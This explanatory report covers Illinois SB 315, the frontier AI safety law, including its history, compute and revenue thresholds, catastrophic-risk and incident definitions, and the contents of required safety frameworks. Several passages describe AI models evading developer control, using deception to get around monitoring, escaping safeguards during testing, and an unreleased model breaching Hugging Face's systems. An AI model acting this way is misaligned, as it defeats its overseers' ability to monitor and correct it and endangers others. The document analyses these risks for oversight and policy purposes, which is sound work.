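# Safety framework and catastrophic risk disclosure duties under Illinois SB 315

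## What is SB 315, and where did its disclosure duties come from?

Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third American state, after California and New York, to have such a law. It applies to companies that train frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. Its heaviest duties are for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

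These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they look for and reduce catastrophic risks in their models. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

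Anyone can read the framework, but developers send the summaries confidentially to a state agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, or IEMA-OHS. The state's freedom of information law does not cover the summaries. The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish a report with each new model, report serious safety incidents, hire an independent auditor every year, protect employees who raise concerns, and file statements identifying their owners. Some of these duties apply only to the large companies.

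### From company policy to state law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests new models against the threshold and lists the safeguards it will add if a model crosses it. Those might include filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

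Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and Britain hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state at what point a risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Nobody could enforce these promises, and a company could rewrite its framework whenever it liked.

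California legislators tried to turn the practice into law that same year. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire yearly auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academic experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency through published safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on companies' claims. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed that advice. It dropped the duty of care and the shutdown requirement but still required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, now called a framework.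 Newsom signed it in September 2025, and from January 2026 large developers risked a fine if they broke their own frameworks.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The newsletter Transformer reported in *We're in the dumbest timeline* that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's wording. The amended law follows the California model and no longer includes an audit duty. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the duty was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

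Each round of bargaining preserved the required documents, but most of the obligations about outcomes were lost. The Illinois Act has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, but no clause in the framework duty requires a particular decision. If a developer writes a promise like Seoul's into its framework, it must keep that promise, because it has to comply with what it published.

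### The Illinois bills

Illinois legislators had been working on the subject since early 2025. On 18 February, Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, introduced House Bill 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The bill would have required developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which it called a "safety and security protocol" as SB 1047 had, and to undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed it.

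HB 3506 would have required much more disclosure than SB 315. Developers would have had to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days. For each type of risk, the report had to assess the company's model that would be most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not", if that was a different model from the one identified in the last report. SB 315 also uses a three-month schedule, which it took from California, but its summaries go only to officials, not the public.

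Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, made a very different proposal on 4 February 2026. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, must have published and followed a safety protocol, and must have published a transparency report when it released the model. Publication was only a condition of this protection, so the bill did not oblige any developer to publish anything. A developer with a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements for such models or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency.

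OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team wrote in testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Transformer, *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). Niedermeyer said OpenAI had liked the bill's contribution to a common national approach and had stayed silent on the safe harbor. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", which Transformer also reported.

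The text that became law came from a third bill. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3312, an earlier version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), on 3 February 2026. It was California's law with the names changed, and in one place Edly-Allen's drafters missed a name: a clause on federal reporting rules still referred to reports "to the State of California". The bill had no audit. It did include a plan for a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. (Transformer traces SB 315 to another bill from that February, SB 3261, but the wording matches SB 3312 almost clause for clause, down to the title.)

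### How the text moved into SB 315, and what changed

SB 3312 never reached a vote of the full Senate. Its sponsor moved the text into SB 315, which had begun in January 2025 as a technical change to the short title of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*. Illinois legislators keep a stock of such placeholder bills. The action history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill had completed two of its three Senate readings by March 2025. A new text could therefore go from filing to a final Senate vote in ten days.

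Edly-Allen filed four floor amendments between 11 and 21 May 2026. The first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) replaced the whole bill with a revised SB 3312, and the second replaced the whole bill again eight days later. The amendments changed the disclosure duties less than two full replacements might suggest.

| | SB 3312 (3 February) | Amendment 1 (11 May) | Amendment 2 (19 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
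| Topics the framework must cover | Ten | The same ten | The same ten |
| Start of the framework duty | No separate date | No separate date | 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to IEMA-OHS | Developer must give the schedule to the Attorney General too | Adds the words "and agreed upon by the Agency" |
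| Risk summaries published with a new model | Any format | Machine-readable format | Machine-readable format |
| Yearly audit | None | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028, with rules on who may audit |

The list of ten topics is word for word the same in SB 3312, both rewrites and the signed Act. Jenna Schweikert of Capitol News Illinois, in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), wrote that the May amendments added some requirements to the framework, but the texts do not support this. The second amendment made its additions elsewhere, mostly in the rules for auditors and in the new ownership filings and fees.

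Two of its changes matter for disclosure. It delayed the framework duty to 2028 without applying that date to the summaries. It also gave IEMA-OHS some say over a reporting schedule that developers would otherwise have set alone, although the clumsy wording leaves unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to updates.

Schweikert reports that the amendments followed recommendations and requests from the emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans, and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. The report does not say which request led to which clause. The auditor rules have the clearest origin. On 13 May the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as the auditor, and six days later Edly-Allen filed a version that required demonstrated competence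 and barred financial ties. The agency is the most likely author of the wording about its agreement, but this is a guess.

The last two amendments only deleted text. The third struck a sentence that would have stopped some local governments from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial messages to consumers. The fourth struck a passage that the second amendment had added on who is responsible for a frontier model after an unrelated company modifies it. That passage addressed one of the opponents' main concerns. Without it, the answer depends on the general definition of a frontier developer.

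### Supporters, opponents and votes

Supporters cited the dangers of AI and the fact that Congress had passed nothing on the subject. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, testified that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The bill was one of eight that Senate Democrats presented in May, and Cunningham, whose own bill had offered the liability shield, described the aim as a "de facto national standard", the Daily Herald reported in *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*.

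OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, with different emphases. Fernandez, speaking for Anthropic, praised its "enforceable accountability", as quoted by Schweikert in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). OpenAI cared most about uniformity. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, explained why in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published nine days after the signing. OpenAI would prefer one federal law, but Lehane argues that states can create a national standard without Congress by passing laws that mirror one another, which he calls "reverse federalism". He counts frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core of that standard, warns states against "policy creep" beyond it, and wants them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

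The organised opposition came from trade groups and focused on the audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" with no national standards to guide them. This is a serious objection, because the bill created no such standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made several arguments of uneven strength. The weakest was that audits would drain start-ups with few or no lawyers. The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that, with AI growing so fast, this is "actually not that much money", but a company of that size can pay an auditor.

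Kudon's observation that Illinois was breaking the uniformity the industry had asked for was better supported, since the state was adding a duty that the other two did not impose in that form. OpenAI, which had pushed hardest for uniformity, accepted the departure anyway. Kudon also worried about companies that adapt open-source models to fields such as law or medicine, and told Beecher Local, in *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), that such work is "potentially going to go away".

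None of this changed many votes. The Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. All five opponents were Republican senators, as Dougherty noted in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The official history also lists the bill as passing both houses on 29 May, because Didech, who sponsored it in the House, filed a motion to reconsider on the day of the vote and withdrew it two days later. Curran, who had made the remark about the neighbour, became a co-sponsor after the Senate vote, as did Cunningham. Build American AI declared its support after the bill passed. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that Transformer, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, links to OpenAI and to Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs Kudon's group.

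## Which companies, models and risks do the duties cover?

The definitions in Section 5 determine most of what the Act covers, and the definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the phrase suggests.

### Frontier models

A frontier model has to be a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, a design for general output, and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. A weather model or a driving system therefore stays outside the Act, however much computing went into it. Training must also have taken more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. (The web copy of the Act from the Illinois General Assembly prints it as "1026", because the superscript has dropped out. Taken literally, that would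 cover practically every foundation model in existence.)

Few developers publish their operation counts, so outsiders estimate them. The usual rule is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the prediction. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those only the active ones count. A model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes out at:

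6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is just over the line. With 15 trillion tokens the same model would need 9 × 10^25 operations and fall just under it.

The smaller version could still be covered, because the Act adds later training to the total. This includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other material modification. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The rule of six works badly for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate huge numbers of trial answers. Under the most natural reading of the Act, the computing used to generate them counts too, but the text is not explicit. The definition also doesn't mention the computing used to run a model once it is in service,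 or to train a larger model whose answers a developer used as training data.

A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or "initiates the training" of one, so the Act can cover a company before its model is finished. The definition leaves unclear whether a company that adapts someone else's model is covered, which was Jeremy Kudon's worry about start-ups in law and medicine. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that, the result is a frontier model, and the start-up did some of the training. But the definition refers to a person who trains "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the start-up used far less, so the better reading is that it is not a frontier developer. Legislators struck a passage that dealt with this question in the fourth amendment to the bill, so a court may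 now have to decide it.

### Companies over the line

At least one model had already passed the threshold when SB 53, the Californian law with the same threshold, was enacted. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Its September 2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Some published guides still say that no model meets the threshold. For example, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* wrongly describes the threshold as "several orders of magnitude above" current training runs.

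*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used Epoch AI data as of May 2026 to count models by training compute. It found three trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that in practice California's definitions would cover only xAI and OpenAI.

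This count is probably too low, because it depends on what outsiders can estimate and several large developers disclose almost nothing about their training. Where Epoch AI lacks direct information, it often infers computing from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimates are uncertain enough that an earlier list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. The number of known models also falls short of the trend in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about ten models over 10^26 by 2026 and about thirty by the start of 2027. Developers may have trained fewer models this large than projected, or they may not have disclosed them.

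A rough calculation in the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* supports the second explanation. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for three months at 40% of capacity, would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The leading companies had more hardware than that by late 2025, so the estimate for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud is about 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. This is an inference from hardware capacity, and neither company has confirmed it.

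| Company | Evidence on training computing | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 3 and Grok 4, both above 4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 in the May 2026 count; forum estimate of about 10^27 for Spud | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 at about 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative; forum estimate of about 10^27 for Mythos | Almost certainly |
| Google DeepMind | No figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but among the five leading developers whose computing capacity Epoch AI tracks | Very likely |
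| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 in a preliminary 2025 estimate; also among the five | Likely |
| Microsoft | On Brookings' list of covered companies, but no estimate for a model of its own | Unclear |

All six are well above the revenue threshold. The best-known developer not covered is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models were trained with too little computing power, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. In 2027, IEMA-OHS has to publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, which should show officially which companies the Illinois law covers.

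### Revenue and the smaller developers

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business in any country counts. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Google DeepMind's revenue is therefore combined with the rest of Alphabet's, and a frontier developer with $20 million in revenue would be large if a retailer with $5 billion in revenue owned it. A minority investment would not normally make the investor an affiliate, although the Act does not define control. A frontier developer that first exceeds the threshold in 2027 becomes large in January 2028.

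| Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, covering such things as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the part outside evaluators played |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make no such statement about following its safety framework |
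| Report critical safety incidents | Write, publish and follow the framework, hire a yearly auditor, and send the state internal-use summaries |
| Leave safety staff free to report dangers and violations, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| | File a yearly ownership statement and pay a share of the state's costs |

The Act's fines of up to $3 million apply only to large developers, which weakens the duties that also cover smaller companies. A smaller company that never published a transparency report would break the law but would not risk these fines.

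Hardly any companies are in this position now, since those that can afford 10^26 operations tend to have large revenue or a rich parent company. That may change as computing gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, a training run that needs $100 million of chips today will need about $20 million worth in four years.

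### Companies outside Illinois

The Act can cover companies headquartered outside Illinois, as all the companies in the list are. From 1 January 2027, Section 18 forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" in Illinois unless it has filed its ownership statement and paid its fee. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but giving outsiders access mainly for research or evaluation does not count. A San Francisco company whose chatbot has customers in Chicago is deploying its model in Illinois, and a company that lets people in Illinois download its weights most likely is too.

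Lawyers disagree about how much of the Act this condition applies to. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats some activity in Illinois as a condition for the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions it only for the ownership filing, which is closer to the text because the sections on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents don't mention where the developer works. A court might still require some link to the state. The difference would matter for a company that blocked Illinois users, or one that used its model only in its own offices outside the state. Both readings cover any developer with a product for the general public.

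A federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would probably have no duties under the Act, because the Act's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework, the published risk summaries and the internal-use summaries all concern catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess or disclose dangers outside the definition of that term. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must arise from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, so even a stored, unreleased model can pose one. The model must also contribute materially to the harm, but it need not be the only cause.

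More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injuries, or the property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. Property can be intangible, so stolen digital currency could count. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
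- evades the control of its developer or user

The three exclusions cover information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Section 25, which is otherwise about penalties, adds that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage.

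If a model repeats a chemical weapon recipe from a public website, the risk from that answer is excluded because the recipe was already available. The exclusion no longer applies if the model then works out why a particular user's attempts are failing, since no website offers that in similar form.

Suppose a model running unattended tricks 250,000 people out of $5,000 each, or $1.25 billion in all. Theft by false pretense is among the listed crimes and nobody is supervising the model, so whether the Act covers the loss depends on the meaning of "single incident", which the Act does not define. The Attorney General could argue that one campaign by one system is a single incident, while the developer would argue that there were 250,000 separate thefts. If thousands of unrelated swindlers each used the model for a few frauds, the total would not matter, because these would be separate incidents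 with humans in charge.

The definition covers an AI agent that breaks into a hospital network with nobody overseeing it and causes the deaths of 60 patients. It does not cover the same attack if a human hacker directs it step by step while the model supplies the expertise. Expert help to a human counts when the human is building one of the listed weapons, but not when the human is carrying out a cyberattack. This is probably the largest gap in the definition. CSIS notes that Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems, and a person using such a tool could do a great deal of damage while supervising it closely.

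The duties also don't cover ordinary accidents. If a model that helps run a power grid makes a mistake under normal supervision and 80 people die in the blackout, the deaths aren't covered because the model has not built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. If news of an AI-run theft reduces a bank's market value by $30 billion, only the stolen money and other damage to property count towards the $1 billion threshold.

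The European Union's code of practice for such models covers a wider range of risks, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Illinois legislators chose a short list of extreme events. This keeps the required documents focused, but they may not address harms that are small individually and large in total.

### Critical safety incidents

Catastrophic risks are about what might happen. The Act has a separate term, critical safety incident, for what has happened and must go to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General, normally within 72 hours. It covers four kinds of event:

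- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

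Tampering with a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model is reportable if it injures even one person. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm, and it doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. Near misses are therefore usually not reportable, including the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt yet.

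California's legislators made this choice first. Late changes to SB 53 narrowed some incident categories to events that actually result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar and warn that governments may be less able to deal with future harms if they receive less information. Their criticism is fair, because a model that escaped its developer's control for a day without hurting anyone might not make the news, while fifty-one casualties would do so even without a reporting law.

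### The dispute over thresholds

Critics of the compute threshold argue that it measures the compute used to train a model, when the danger comes from what the model can do. Governor Newsom made this point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. There is some evidence that larger models are not always more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. DeepSeek's models fall below the threshold, but Singer and Phillips-Robins report that federal testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

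A newer problem, raised in *Beyond Training* (2026), is that a model can make up for less training by working longer on each question, for example by producing many answers and choosing among them. The paper suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that works this way. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, but the problem applies directly to Illinois, which counts only training operations.

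*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules provide no independent technical way to confirm what developers report, or to detect when a developer has stayed under a threshold by distillation, which is training a small model on a larger one's answers. Illinois does not require developers to report how much compute they used, even in their transparency reports. IEMA-OHS might be able to ask for that figure in the ownership statement, because the agency can partly decide what the statement contains.

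Another complaint is that the revenue test creates a "regulatory cliff", which Brookings describes as a worry that companies will arrange their business to stay just below $500 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet on sale could also fall below the threshold, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have covered such a laboratory, because it applied to companies with about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

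Defenders of the thresholds mostly concede that they are crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" that have to compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure. Developers, at least, can measure the computing used in training, and they can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. Computing also tracks ability reasonably well across the whole range of models, as Epoch AI argues from test results, even if it ranks the top few badly. Anthropic (2025) called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" while admitting that some powerful models might not be covered, and defended the exemption for small companies by arguing that they are less likely to build such models. That argument holds as long as training at this scale stays expensive.

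Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds some in favour, some against, and others who would use them only alongside closer measures of risk, such as capability test results. Combining the two would answer much of the criticism, but someone would have to run the capability tests on models that the law did not yet cover.

The Illinois thresholds are fixed in the statute, so the General Assembly would have to pass another law to change them. IEMA-OHS may recommend changes in its yearly reports, the first of which is due by 1 January 2029. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the state's definitions need updating. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU threshold. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official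 raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), but this would help only if a threshold had become too low.

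## What must the published safety framework contain, and when may it change?

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have a safety framework for their frontier models. They have to write it, implement it, comply with it, and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on their websites. SB 315 lists ten topics the framework must cover and leaves the developer to decide what to write about each.

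### The four verbs

Suppose a company wants a safety committee to review every new model. To write a framework, it has to put this rule in a document. To implement the rule, it has to appoint the committee and give it staff and access to test results. To comply, it has to send every model through the committee, even one that is behind schedule. If it sets up the committee but bypasses it once, it has implemented its framework without complying with it. The company also has to publish the framework where visitors to its website can easily find it.

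For each topic, the framework need only describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" it. The Act doesn't require particular tests or safeguards, and it sets no level of acceptable risk. A developer could announce that it accepts a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, follow its own procedures, and satisfy this duty. Another developer that set its limit at one in a million and knowingly released a model with a risk of one in 100,000 would risk a fine, even though that risk is a thousand times lower than the one the first developer accepts.

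The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison fits the duty to publish better than the duty to comply. A company can usually depart from a business plan it has described to investors, but a developer that departs from its framework violates the Act unless it changes the framework first.

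Companies can also choose which promises to put in the binding document. California already has a near-identical duty, and both OpenAI and Anthropic met it by writing a new document alongside their older safety policies. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to its older Preparedness Framework and identified the new document as its framework under California law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". Illinois will probably get the same documents with small changes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers work out how to combine their Illinois compliance programs with those for California and New York.

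A company's best-known safety promises may therefore not be in the document it legally has to follow. The Act still forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. It also defines a framework simply as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy is part of the framework whatever its title, though no court has considered that argument.

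### Nine topics, answered thinly or fully

One of the ten topics is the security of unreleased model weights. The table gives invented answers to the other nine to show how much two frameworks could differ.

| Topic | A minimal answer | A substantial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and industry best practices | "Recognised standards inform our approach" | Names each standard and the parts the company has adopted or rejected |
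| Capability thresholds | "We assess models for dangerous capabilities" | Defines each capability, the test for it and the score that counts |
| Mitigations | "We apply appropriate safeguards" | Ties each threshold to particular safeguards and a measure of how well they must work |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | "Senior staff consider safety before launch" | Names who decides, the evidence they need, and what would make them refuse |
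| Third-party assessment | "We may consult outside experts" | Sets out when outsiders must test a model, with what access, and whether they may publish |
| Updates | "We update this document as needed" | Lists events that trigger a review, and defines a "substantially modified" model |
| Critical safety incidents | "We have a response process" | Names who is on call, who can shut a model down, and who reports to the state |
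| Internal governance | "Our leadership oversees safety" | Gives one officer responsibility, gives the board a role, and provides for checks on staff |
| Risks from internal use | "We monitor our internal systems" | Lists what the company's own AI agents can access and how staff would notice one evading its controls |

OpenAI says close to the minimum about standards. It writes that its approach is informed by international standards such as ISO 42001 and by the risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. An auditor could not tell from this which parts of the standards or the framework OpenAI follows.

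Developers must publish a transparency report with each substantially modified model, but the Act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides. A company that improves its model every month could count a model as substantially modified only when it crosses a new danger threshold, and would then publish far fewer reports than a competitor with a broader definition.

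### Thresholds and mitigations

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published safety policies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first among the elements these policies share. The Act allows several tiers of threshold for each danger, and OpenAI uses three. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

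For its second tier, OpenAI compares the help a model provides with what tools available in 2021 could provide. This is sensible because, if it compared each model with the previous one, small increases could add up to a large danger without any single model reaching the threshold.

OpenAI decides whether a model meets these descriptions by running evaluations with pass marks set in advance, then making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework doesn't give the pass marks, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out.

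Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a more exact threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly compresses two normal years of AI progress into one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models advance by an effective factor of 3 × 3 = 9, so two years of progress would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Someone must still judge how much of the acceleration is due to automation.

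The Act requires the framework to describe how a developer applies mitigations "based on the results" of its threshold assessments. A framework that listed safeguards without connecting them to test results would arguably not cover this topic. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's capabilities, but doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a tier. Anthropic goes further for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It commits to filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. An auditor could check this by running the old and new filters on the same requests. But the commitment is in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so it is legally binding only if Anthropic repeats it in its compliance framework.

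### The decision to release a model or use it inside the company

A framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Covering internal use matters because a company may use its most capable model well before releasing it to customers.

The Act doesn't define "extensively". A company with 5,000 employees might give a new model to 50 researchers and call this limited use, even if those researchers let it run the systems that train the next model. A good framework would therefore consider what the model can do and access, as well as how many people use it. Anthropic takes this approach in its public risk reports, which must cover at least any unreleased model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

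OpenAI promises that if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model until it has added enough mitigations. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and records foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. An auditor could ask to see these records. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its framework gives no figure for it.

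This topic does not cover training. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes several incidents, including this one, in which models escaped safeguards during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A company could leave this step out of its Illinois framework and still cover all ten topics.

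### Outside evaluators and internal governance

The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. It doesn't clearly require the developer to use any. On a literal reading, a developer could satisfy this requirement by writing that it rarely uses them. The yearly audit would not guarantee an outside assessment of these matters, because the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under Section 10 and doesn't have to test any models.

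OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that nobody can meaningfully audit commitments of this kind. That is true here, because "may" allows OpenAI to consult no one.

Anthropic has much more detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly unredacted version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. However, a review is required in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. Because they apply so rarely, these detailed rules may constrain a company less than a short rule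 that covers every release.

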